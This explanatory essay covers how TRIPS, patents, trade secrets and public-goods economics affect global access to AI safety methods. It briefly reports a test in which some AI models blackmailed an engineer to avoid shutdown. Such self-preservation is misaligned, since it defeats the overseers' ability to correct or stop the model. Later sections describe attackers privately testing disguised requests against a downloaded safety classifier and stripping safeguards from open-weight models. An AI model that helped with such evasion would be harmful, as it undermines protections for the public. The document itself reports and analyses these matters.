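# Intellectual Property and Global Access to AI Safety Knowledge

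## Patents, trade secrets and the TRIPS Agreement

Intellectual property rights let people control the use of what they have invented, written or kept secret. AI safety is the work of making AI systems behave as their makers and users intend, and of finding out when they do not. Private companies do much of this work and own the results, so intellectual property law affects who can use them. The main international rules on that ownership are in the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995 and which every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must accept. Governments have fought over TRIPS mostly because of medicines, and that fight is the best-documented precedent for a dispute over who may use AI safety methods.

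A health ministry in a country with no leading AI developer may face several obstacles if it wants to put an AI assistant into public clinics using the best available safety methods. Somebody may hold a patent on a method in that country and refuse permission to use it. A company may keep the method secret, in which case the ministry does not even know what to ask for. The ministry may have a copy of the software under a contract that forbids the intended use. Or there may be no legal obstacle, and the ministry may simply lack engineers and computers. No single remedy removes all of these obstacles. The best-known remedy from the history of medicines is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent. On the text of TRIPS, it removes only the patent obstacle.

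### What the ministry would need

Safety methods include training methods, which change a model's behaviour by changing what it learns from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) described one from the AI company Anthropic. They trained older versions of its model, Claude, to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

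The test, which Anthropic had published a year earlier, is itself safety knowledge. It put models from across the industry into invented situations, where some took drastic steps such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Even without the training method, a ministry could use the test to tell a bad model from a better one before buying.

A monitoring classifier is a model that checks another system's inputs and outputs and flags problems. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the release of two. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the classifier judges whether each message breaks it. The licence lets anyone use, change and deploy both models, so the ministry could download one today without asking permission.

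An incident report describes a failure. It might explain how an AI agent came to delete a clinic's records, what the monitoring missed and how the operator stopped it. Model access means being able to work with a system directly, as when a developer lets outside testers question an unreleased model for a few weeks. Unlike a report or a method, access is hard to write down and pass on, and the developer can withdraw it.

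The fullest form of access to an AI model is access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists 21 billion weights for the smaller of the two OpenAI classifiers and 117 billion for the larger, which still fits on a laptop's disk. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for new purposes, and OpenAI publishes guides to doing both. They can also train the model to stop behaving safely. People call a model "open-weight" when anyone can download the file. The leading companies keep the weights of most of their strongest models on their own servers and sell only the outputs, so customers never have the weights themselves.

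### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and contracts

Four kinds of legal control could restrict the ministry's access to these things: patents, copyright, trade secrets ("undisclosed information" in the treaty) and contract. TRIPS sets minimum standards for the first three, while contract is mostly a matter of national law. The table follows the treaty as amended, the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), and uses national law to fill the gaps.

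| | What the holder can stop | How long it lasts | Must the holder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Making, using, selling or importing the invention, even by someone who thought of it independently | At least 20 years from the application | Yes, clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out |
| Copyright | Copying a particular text or program, but not using the idea in it | Usually the author's life plus 50 years or more; at least 50 years from publication for most company works | No |
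| Trade secret | Getting, using or revealing the information by dishonest means | As long as it stays secret | No, and publishing ends the right |
| Contract | Whatever the other side agreed not to do | As long as the agreement runs | No |

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for telling the public how it works. The right applies only in the territory of the state that grants it. If a company patents a safety technique only in the United States, engineers in Nairobi may read the American patent and use the technique freely at home. A patent also does not certify an invention's quality or safety. The WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006), a fact sheet for the public, explains that a patent on a medicine gives a right to exclude others and has no bearing on whether the medicine is safe. The same would be true of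 a patented AI safeguard.

Copyright has a limited effect on access to AI safety knowledge because TRIPS expressly excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation from protection. Copyright protects a classifier's code as a literary work, and it can protect the selection and arrangement of the questions in a test. But an engineer who reads a paper about a training method can write new code that does the same thing without infringing copyright.

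Trade secret law protects undisclosed information, whereas a patent requires its holder to disclose the invention. To qualify, information has to be unknown to people in the field and valuable because of that, and its holder has to have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder then has a claim against people who obtain it through, for example, a breach of confidence or contract, and against third parties who knew of the breach or were grossly negligent in missing it. The holder has no claim against a rival laboratory that finds the same training technique through its own experiments. A company may prefer secrecy to a patent because it requires no application, has no fixed end date and gives competitors no instructions. However, it also leaves a ministry with no published description of the technique to read.

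Contracts bind only the people who accept them, but they can forbid those people from doing almost anything, including acts that no patent or copyright covers. TRIPS lists breach of contract among the dishonest ways of obtaining a secret, and its Article 40 allows governments to act against licence terms that abuse intellectual property rights and harm competition. It is harder to say whether patent, copyright, trade secret or contract protects a model's weights, and the answer affects how far a compulsory licence could go.

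### What TRIPS requires of governments

Before TRIPS, patent rules varied widely between countries. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that half of the 98 members of the Paris Convention, the main earlier patent treaty, did not patent medicines as products. Even among rich countries, Italy and Sweden began granting such patents only in 1978, and Spain in 1992. TRIPS ended most of these differences. Every country that joined the WTO had to accept TRIPS, and other members could bring a complaint before the WTO's dispute panels if it did not comply.

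Article 27 of the TRIPS Agreement requires members to offer patents for inventions "in all fields of technology" if they are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. Members may not treat one field worse than another, so a country appears unable to refuse patents on AI safety techniques just because it would like everyone to use them. Governments may refuse a patent where they need to prevent an invention's commercial use in order to protect life, health or public order, but this exception does not suit a safety technique, which a government wants people to use. They have more room in deciding what counts as an "invention", which the treaty does not define. European patent law, for instance, refuses patents on developments that have no technical effect, and many AI methods are mathematics and software.

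Article 30 lets a country write limited exceptions into its patent law, provided they do not unreasonably conflict with the normal exploitation of the patent or unreasonably harm its owner's legitimate interests. Nobody has to ask permission or pay to use such an exception. Many countries let researchers use a patented invention in order to study it. Some also let makers of generic medicines prepare their applications for approval before the patent expires, and in 2000 a WTO panel upheld Canada's version of that rule. By analogy, a university that takes apart a patented safety technique to see whether it works has a good case under a research exception, but a ministry that uses the technique in its clinics does not.

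For that, it would need Article 31, which governs compulsory licences. The phrase itself does not appear in TRIPS; the heading is "Other Use Without Authorization of the Right Holder". Although the public debate is nearly all about drugs, the article applies to patents in any field. Suppose a local company wants to sell a monitoring classifier built on a patented method, and the owner will not deal. The process runs roughly like this:

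1. The country needs a law of its own that allows compulsory licences. The government then has to judge each request on its merits, which makes it hard to license all AI safety patents at a stroke.
2. The company must already have asked the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get one within a reasonable time. The government may drop this step in a national emergency or other extreme urgency, for public non-commercial use, or to correct conduct that a court or agency has found anti-competitive.
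3. The licence covers only the purpose for which the government grants it. For semiconductor technology, that purpose can only be public non-commercial use or a remedy for anti-competitive conduct. This limit has nothing to do with safety techniques as such, but it does affect patents on the chips that AI runs on.
4. The licence cannot be exclusive, so the owner can go on using the invention and licensing it to others. The company cannot sell the licence on except along with the business that uses it.
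5. The company must supply mainly the domestic market.
6. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", a fee that reflects the economic value of the licence.
7. The owner can ask a court, or another independent higher authority, to review both the licence and the fee.
8. If the circumstances behind the licence end and seem unlikely to return, the government must be able to end the licence too, with due protection for the company that relied on it.

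Further conditions apply when the company has patented an improvement that it cannot use without infringing the earlier patent. The improvement must be an important technical advance of considerable economic significance, and the owner of the earlier patent can demand a licence to it in return. This could come up often in a field where most methods build on somebody else's.

The process is easier for the ministry than for the company. Running an assistant in free public clinics would probably count as public non-commercial use, so the ministry could skip the negotiation, as long as it told the owner promptly and paid. TRIPS also lets a country limit the owner's court remedy for such use to payment of the fee. This puts the ministry in a strong position, provided that a patent is the obstacle and the ministry's engineers can learn enough from the patent document and the published literature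 to make the method work.

### HIV medicines and the Doha Declaration

Few people outside patent law paid attention to Article 31 until the AIDS crisis. In 1996 a combination of antiretroviral drugs was shown to make HIV infection, until then usually fatal, a manageable illness. Around 2000 the patented drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and about one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had treatment. South Africa amended its Medicines Act in 1997 to make cheaper medicines available, and early in 1998 about forty drug companies sued the government, arguing that the changes violated the constitution and TRIPS.

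Meanwhile, generic manufacturers in India, where medicines could not yet be patented as products, were competing on price. In early 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, when the lowest public price from the original makers was about $1,000. In April, after an international outcry, the companies dropped the South African case. This account comes from 't Hoen and colleagues, some of whom worked for organisations that campaign for access to medicines. That may have influenced their view of the companies, but the sequence of events does not depend on it.

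The lawsuit had exposed uncertainty about how far other countries would tolerate the use of TRIPS flexibilities, the provisions that let governments limit patent rights. The African members of the WTO pressed for clarification, and in November 2001 ministers meeting in Doha adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health. They affirmed that each member may grant compulsory licences, has "the freedom to determine the grounds" for them, and may decide for itself what counts as a national emergency. They named HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as crises that could qualify.

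The Doha Declaration settled how members would interpret TRIPS on public health, without changing the treaty's wording. A government that wanted a compulsory licence for an AI safety technique would get some help from the declaration's general language about the grounds for such licences, but its better argument would be Article 31 of TRIPS, which contains no list of permitted grounds.

A government can grant a compulsory licence without an emergency. Under Article 31, an emergency only excuses the applicant from first trying to negotiate with the patent owner. Many people think an emergency is required, and *The Most Common Misunderstanding about Compulsory Licensing* ('t Hoen) describes a lobbyist for the American drug industry implying this while citing a WTO fact sheet that states the opposite. Rich countries can use compulsory licences too. *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on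 Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (Correa, 2018) notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld one for an HIV drug.

The Doha Declaration left a problem unresolved for countries without drug factories. Article 31(f) requires a compulsory licence to serve mainly the domestic market. These countries can issue licences, but they have no domestic manufacturer to make the drug, and a foreign manufacturer working under a compulsory licence may not produce mainly for export. WTO members agreed a waiver in 2003 and later made it a permanent amendment, Article 31*bis*, which took effect in 2017.

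Under this system, the importing country tells the WTO which product it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least-developed countries, it must also show that it lacks the capacity to make the drug. If the drug is patented there, the country also grants its own compulsory licence or declares that it will. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make only that quantity, ship all of it to the importer and mark it to prevent diversion to richer markets. Patent owners receive their fee once, in the exporting country. 't Hoen and colleagues called this solution "deeply flawed", and its complexity might lead a small health ministry to give up on it.

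Article 31*bis* covers only pharmaceutical products. If a country without AI engineers wanted a foreign firm to build a patented safety technique into products for it under a compulsory licence, the firm would still have to follow the older rule that production under such a licence must mainly supply its own domestic market.

### Secrets, and the poorest countries

Article 39 of TRIPS requires countries to protect trade secrets. The rules on compulsory licences in Article 31 concern "the subject matter of a patent", and the treaty has no equivalent procedure for a government to license a company's trade secret to someone else. The treaty also does not oblige companies to reveal their secrets. A country could try to write a law providing for either, but would have to reconcile it with its duty to protect trade secrets.

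Article 39 has a special rule for the test data that governments require before they approve medicines and agricultural chemicals. Governments must protect those data against unfair commercial use. They may disclose them only where necessary to protect the public, or where they have taken steps to prevent such use. The rule does not cover safety tests that an AI company gives to a regulator, so only the general protection for secrets applies to them.

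Under Article 66.1, the least-developed WTO members need not apply most of TRIPS during a transition period, which members have extended more than once. The current extension, set out in the WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021), runs until 1 July 2034, or until a country leaves the least-developed group if that comes sooner. Until then, only the articles on equal treatment of foreigners bind these countries. *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* counts 37 such members. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* (Tenni, Moir and colleagues, 2022) records a separate exemption for medicines that lasts until 2033.

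If the ministry's country is a least-developed WTO member, TRIPS does not require it to recognise patents on safety techniques or protect trade secrets before 2034. It should still check its own laws, because some of these countries have patent laws. The exemption also does not give the country access to methods that companies keep in their own files. To address this, Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to least-developed members, but it sets no amount or deadline.

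### Public goods and club goods

Lawyers classify knowledge by the legal right that covers it, while economists classify it by whether it is rival and excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. Together these properties give four kinds of good. The examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues in several countries on whether AI safety is a public good, the last of the four kinds.

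| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: an academic journal |
| **Not excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

A published safety method with no patent on it is close to a pure public good, because any number of developers can use it at once and nobody can practicably stop them. If the method is patented, it becomes a club good in the countries where the patent is in force and remains a public good elsewhere. A secret method is also a club good, perhaps with only one member, because its owner excludes other developers even though it would work just as well if they all used it.

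Blomquist and colleagues recognise that intellectual property can restrict safety knowledge, but they expect the knowledge to spread through the field eventually, partly because AI researchers tend to publish openly. This is plainly right for patents, which expire, but less certain for trade secrets, which do not. The spread of trade secrets depends on leaks, staff changing jobs and rivals making the same discovery, all of which happen in AI but none of which the law guarantees.

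Model weights are a club good as long as the developer guards them. They are non-rival because copying the file takes nothing from the original, and excludable because good server security can keep others out. Once the developer posts them for download, they become, for practical purposes, a public good, and the developer cannot reverse the decision because other people already have copies. The chips, electricity and engineers' time needed to run the weights are still private goods, so a ministry with free weights still needs a budget for computers to provide an assistant in its clinics.

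## The case for AI safety research as a global public good

The argument for sharing AI safety research starts from a standard result in economics. When many people benefit from something and nobody can exclude those who don't pay, each has a reason to wait for others to pay, and it may never get made. A government can solve this problem within its own country by taxing everybody, but no government can tax the whole world, so goods whose benefits cross every border tend to be underfunded.

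Suppose a method for catching AI agents that conceal their actions would cost 10 to develop, and whoever developed it would publish it for anyone to use. Five rich countries value the method at 4 each and five poor ones value it at 1 each, so it would be worth 25 to the ten countries together, a net gain of 15. But a rich country that paid for it alone would spend 10 to get 4, and a poor one would spend 10 to get 1. If each government considers only its own costs and benefits, none will pay for the method and it won't be developed.

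If each country paid 40 per cent of what the method is worth to it, the rich countries would pay 1.6 each and the poor ones 0.4, which would cover the cost of 10 and leave every country better off. But a country that refuses to pay gets the method anyway. Three of the rich countries could fund it without the other seven, since it is worth 12 to those three together. Each would pay 3.33 and gain 0.67. The two rich countries that stayed out would each gain 4, six times as much, so each of the five would rather be one of those two. The method goes unbuilt while they wait for one another to pay.

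If one country valued the method at 12, however, that country would develop it alone, and the other nine would benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called a group like this a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers may belong to one for AI safety. They warn that powers acting alone may also speed up the race between them, which would undo some of the benefit.

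Companies face the same incentives. A developer bears the whole cost of a safety method but collects only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to its rivals' customers and to people who never use AI. This is a theoretical prediction, and nobody has measured what safety methods are worth to each country or company. Developers do give some methods away. For example, OpenAI's safeguard classifiers are free to download, and Anthropic's account of its training on ethical dilemmas is free to read. A developer will also pay for a method that stops its chatbot from insulting customers. The argument for public money is much stronger for methods that mostly protect people other than the developer's customers, such as those meant to prevent a disaster that would hit every country.

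### How contributions add up

Developers' safety efforts can combine in different ways to make the world safer, and who ought to share research with whom depends on how they combine. In a simple example, three developers have put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety, and the strongest has one more unit to spend, either on its own systems or on helping the weakest. The table shows how safe the world is under each choice, for each way the efforts could combine.

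| | Safety now | Strongest spends the unit on itself | Strongest spends it on the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of efforts** | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| **Weakest link** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Single best effort** | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Incident reporting is close to a sum of efforts, because each report adds a little, whoever sends it. A hospital in Brazil and a bank in South Korea might each see the same model fail twice in a year and think little of it, while someone with reports from five hundred users would spot the pattern. Sharing therefore has to run in every direction, and a contract that forbids customers to talk about failures makes the total smaller. Blomquist and colleagues' example of a sum of efforts is common standards for assessing safety. They compare these to the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which needed both the countries that made them and the countries that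 used them. They also point out that developers may weaken such an effort by moving to places with lighter rules.

In a weakest-link case, everyone is only as safe as the least careful participant. Suppose a small firm runs AI agents without proper monitoring, and some of them start breaking into computers abroad. The victims may include the company with the best safety team in the world. According to the table, that company gains nothing from spending more on its own safety, and can become safer only by making the small firm safer. If it keeps a good monitoring method secret, it therefore harms itself as well as everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak can start anywhere and cross borders, and they conclude that basic safety and monitoring should come first wherever people develop or deploy AI.

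The ten-country example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the monitoring method now exists but protects anyone only if all ten countries run it. Running it costs each of the five poor countries 1.5, and each values the protection at 1, so none of them runs it. The rich countries then lose protection worth 20 to them in total, although 2.5 would cover the poor countries' combined shortfall. Any one rich country could pay that 2.5 itself and still be 1.5 ahead, provided its own running costs are small. Waiting for others to pay is much less of a problem here because one country can cover the whole sum.

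Few AI risks depend entirely on the weakest participant. A firm with a handful of computers can do less damage than one with a hundred thousand, and defenders elsewhere will stop some of the harm. The weakest participant may also receive a safety method and never use it, through carelessness or a lack of engineers. Still, the weakest-link case is the best argument for sharing that a self-interested company is likely to hear, because it doesn't rely on generosity.

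When a public good depends on a single best effort, one success is enough for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified. If one team worked out how to do this for large AI models, a second team's independent discovery would add almost nothing. The original ten-country example is also a single-best-effort case. The world needs somebody to spend 10 once, and five countries that each spend 2 on separate, unfinished projects have wasted their money. The sensible policy is to concentrate funds on the strongest teams and then spread the result. Unless the funders have settled the terms of sharing in advance, though, the world depends on the goodwill of whoever succeeds first.

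Many safety methods become a different type of public good once they have been invented. A monitoring classifier, for example, needs one good team to invent it, but then every operator needs to run it. Funding should therefore go to a few teams to develop a method, and the finished method should be available to every operator. This is roughly what people mean when they call for publicly funded, openly shared safety research.

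### Who calls what a public good

Four groups used the phrase between July and September 2024, each for something different. The best known are the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and the West. They met in Venice in September. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

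IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Because the risks are global, it considers it necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". It asks states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. It also calls on governments to require a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, before developers deploy any model above a set level of capability. Developers would also have to give independent auditors access to their staff, systems and records.

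To address underprovision, they proposed international funds for research on safety and on ways of checking developers' claims. They wanted these funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the magazine *Noema*, puts the target at a third. Neither version includes a request that companies give up patents or trade secrets. Ya-Qin Zhang, a participant and former Baidu president, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements when making policy.

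Later that month, at the United Nations in New York, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Bengio, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), which is addressed to scientists and governments. Its heading "Fostering AI as a global public good" applies the phrase to AI itself, for purposes such as better health and education. In a separate item, the signatories commit to promoting open science, particularly in work that matters for governance and safety. They include people from Google, IBM and the South Korean company NAVER, but the commitment does not oblige their employers to publish anything.

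*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, argues that countries pool scientific knowledge about AI most efficiently at the global level, where they can make a "joint investment in a global public good" and stop duplicating each other's work. *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese document by Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues, was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Blomquist and colleagues describe its shared good as the ability to govern AI well, which countries can learn from one another.

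In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues published a paper examining AI safety as a global public good, without recommending particular policies. Its 16 authors came from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere. The paper separates the good everyone wants, such as safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools for producing it, such as tests and technical protocols, some of which their owners can keep private. One question it leaves for later research is whether patents and trade secrets might sometimes limit the benefits of safety work to a few while its failures harm everyone. People who want safety methods shared believe this already happens.

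Some of the same people wrote or backed more than one of these five documents, so they are not five independent endorsements. Bengio helped to write the Venice statement and co-sponsored the declaration in New York. Kai Jia and Jing Zhao worked on the Chinese report and on the 2025 paper, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the declaration and co-wrote the paper. The agreement between Chinese and Western specialists on a text about safety is still significant, because their governments agreed on little else in technology policy.

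Governments have mostly used the phrase "public good" for AI in general. The opening of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The full text, as carried in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has a section on safety that calls for countries to share information about threats and best practice, and a passage on AI in public services that calls for respect for patents and software copyrights. The plan therefore does not offer health ministries free use of patented safeguards.

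A year later, opening the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi said that China "is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). His new offers were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional centres for AI applications, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had been set up in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). None of the new offers is a safety method, though the training would help ministries that are short of engineers.

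At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, co-chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said that countries must start turning AI into a global public good "while ensuring safety by design and meaningful human oversight" (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who helped lead the safety discussions there, came closer to asking for shared safety knowledge, though they did not use the phrase. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they wrote that developers should publish their safety protocols and that somebody should monitor and report incidents after release. They also wanted a common safety baseline drawn up by the UN and a trust fund to bring poorer countries into the talks.

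The United States has taken a different approach. Its representative in Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. In the economists' terms, what officials learn this way is a club good unless they publish it.

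Calling AI itself a public good is a much bigger claim than calling safety research one. Someone who wants every developer to have the best monitoring methods can also want the weights of the most powerful models kept secure. Anyone who says AI itself should be a public good has to explain how that is compatible with securing those weights. A government that uses the phrase "public good" may be making either claim, so the phrase alone doesn't show that it supports shared safety research.

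### Objections and replies

Some critics think calling AI safety research a global public good lets the leading developers off too lightly. A few companies build the most capable systems, and a few governments are in a position to regulate them. If everyone treats safety as a problem for the whole world, these companies and governments can say they are waiting for the rest. Blomquist and colleagues take this worry seriously. As a precedent, they cite an account of the Paris Agreement negotiations in which powerful states pushed to weaken the binding commitments that mattered most to small countries in immediate danger.

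Countries can share a benefit without paying equal shares of its cost. In the ten-country example, the split that looked fair had each rich country paying four times as much as each poor one. The UN climate convention calls this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the scientists in Venice combined the public-good label with heavy duties for developers in particular. Blomquist and colleagues also favour starting with national and regional rules, since international standards for nuclear, aviation and food safety developed from such rules. This argument is good in theory, but the climate talks are a reason to write down who owes what early, before everybody gets used to the public-good label.

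Another objection is that talk of benefits to all humanity can hide how unequal the beneficiaries are. The underprovision calculation has this flaw built in. Suppose a second method, also costing 10, would test whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in languages spoken only in the five poor countries. The poor countries value it at 1 each and the rich ones at nothing, so its total value is 5 and, by the usual calculation, nobody should develop it. But 1 may be all that a poor health ministry can afford, in which case the calculation measures the ministry's budget rather than the danger to its patients.

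Poor countries may also suspect that safety rules written elsewhere will slow their own use of AI, much as some feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Their priorities seem to differ. More than 1,500 groups and individuals sent submissions before the Geneva dialogue, and governments were the only category of respondent to put building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. Control of the technology is also uneven. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel on AI for the estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. In *Ai for the common good* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues that a few companies own systems built on generations of publicly funded science, and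 that some general-purpose models should have public or cooperative backing.

Supporters of sharing can accept nearly all of this. They can ask funders to choose projects by the number of people at risk instead of by willingness to pay, and to fund engineers and computers as well as research. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue, similarly refers to building "capacity, not access alone". Supporters cannot, however, claim that publishing a method makes it equally useful everywhere. A laboratory in London could start using a new safety method within days, while the ministry in the earlier example might need a year and a foreign contractor.

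The strongest objection is that a safe world is a public good, but the methods for producing it need not be. No country's people can be excluded from the benefits of a world without AI disasters, but methods can be withheld. Disease eradication is on Blomquist and colleagues' list of global public goods, yet a vaccine maker can withhold the recipe. A patented or secret training method is likewise a club good, and the global nature of the risk, which is the reason the Venice scientists gave, does not change that.

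Supporters are better off conceding this. They can then argue that governments should pay for the methods and make sure they spread, because the result is public and, in weakest-link cases, depends on people who do not have the methods. That position is reasonable, but it needs more support than calling the research a public good provides. In particular, the ten-country example assumed that whoever developed the method would publish it. An owner who can shut out countries that have not paid can also charge them, and might cover the cost of 10 that way.

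## The case for keeping safety research proprietary

Ownership offers a way out of the deadlock in which ten countries each wait for the others to pay for a safety method. Suppose a developer in one of the five rich countries has an exclusive worldwide right to the method, and treat the developer and its home country as a single party. The other four rich countries will each pay up to 4, which brings in 16, and the method is worth another 4 at home. Since it costs 10 to develop, the developer ends up 10 ahead and does the work without anyone having to negotiate a treaty or raise a tax.

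### Who pays and who goes without

The developer could instead charge everyone 1, the most the five poor countries would pay. All nine other countries would buy, but the developer would collect 9 instead of 16 and gain only 3 after its costs. It therefore charges 4, and the poor countries go without. They lose benefits worth 5, even though the method already exists and copying it costs almost nothing.

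| Price | Countries using the method | Owner's gain | Other rich countries' gain | Poor countries' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusive right, so no method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to everyone | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 to everyone | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 to the rich, free to the poor | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 to the rich, 1 to the poor | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A licence covering only the five poor countries would restore the missing 5 and cost the owner nothing, because those countries would not have paid 4 anyway. The owner might even sell them the licence for a little under 1 each and keep most of the 5. So someone can support exclusive rights without defending the exclusion of poor countries.

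The arrangement fails if the method leaks back to the rich buyers. If all four got free copies, the owner would earn only the 4 from home against a cost of 10, and a developer who expected this wouldn't start. The owner can lose two of the four buyers and still cover the cost, since that leaves 12, but losing three leaves only 8. Customs officers can look for the marked packaging that Article 31*bis* requires on exported medicines, but they have nothing similar to look for when an engineer emails a file.

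A leak does less damage to a patent owner than to a firm that relies on secrecy. If a patented method spreads from a poor country to a rich one, the owner still has its patent in the rich country and can sue anyone it catches using the method there. If a licensee posts a secret method on the internet, the owner can sue the licensee, but the method is no longer secret. A firm that relies on secrecy therefore has a reason to refuse poor countries a licence that a patent owner could grant with little risk.

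OpenAI has made a different financial argument, based on selling AI rather than safety methods. In a comment to a US agency studying open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) said it had sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 instead of releasing the weights partly because the income would help pay for its research, including work on safety. This is a good argument for protecting the model that earns the money but a weak one for keeping safety research secret, because a firm can publish a safety method without losing much, as OpenAI did with its safeguard classifiers.

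### Safety as a selling point

A firm may have a commercial reason to keep a safety method secret even if it never sells the method. For example, two firms might each sell AI assistants to 50 hospitals and earn 1 unit a year from each hospital. If one firm spends 10 units on a training method that halves the rate of dangerous advice, and 20 of its rival's hospitals switch to it, the firm recovers the cost within a year. If it had published the method immediately, the rival would have copied it, no hospitals would have switched, and the firm would have been 10 units worse off. Losing 20 customers also gives the rival a strong reason to do its own safety research.

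Hospitals can only switch if they can tell which assistant is safer, and they should not rely on sellers' claims to decide. The argument therefore depends on tests that apply to every seller and that buyers trust. A firm can still compete on safety while keeping its training method secret, but it must disclose its test results.

Competition also does little about harms to outsiders. A hospital cares much more about whether an assistant misleads its patients than whether the same model would help a stranger break into a bank. A firm with a reputation for safety also has more to lose by reporting its own incidents.

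### Secrecy and control

Some safeguards work better when attackers can't study them. For example, if an attacker can reach a classifier that blocks requests for help with malicious software only through the developer's service, they have to test disguised requests there, and the developer may notice repeated attempts and close the account. Someone with a copy of the classifier can test requests privately as often as they like and send only a version that gets through. OpenAI's safeguard classifiers can be tested this way, although each operator writes its own policy for them, and an attacker who doesn't know the policy still has to guess.

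Hiding the details of AI safeguards may delay attackers while the safeguards are still fragile. Security engineers tend to distrust this argument. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use only ciphers that would stay secure if the enemy captured everything but the key, and the profession has mostly agreed with him since. But a good cipher can meet that standard, while attackers regularly find ways around AI safeguards.

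OpenAI's comment suggests a form of secrecy that lasts only as long as it is useful. If a new model posed severe risks, the developer might limit access or warn the operators of power grids and similar systems before releasing it widely. OpenAI compared this to "responsible disclosure", in which researchers who find a software flaw keep it quiet until others have had time to fix it. A developer that discovered a new way to defeat safeguards could similarly tell other developers at once and the public some months later, whereas trade secret law sets no date for disclosure.

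An owner also has more control over a system that it runs on its own servers. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI ever noticing. The owner can also fix a faulty safeguard for every customer at once, whereas a fix for downloaded software reaches only the operators who install it.

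In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described what happens without that control. An American developer had reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because anyone can download the Zhipu model, the committees wrote, anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The episode also suggests that control has limits, since holding back Mythos Preview kept a comparable ability out of public hands for only about five months.

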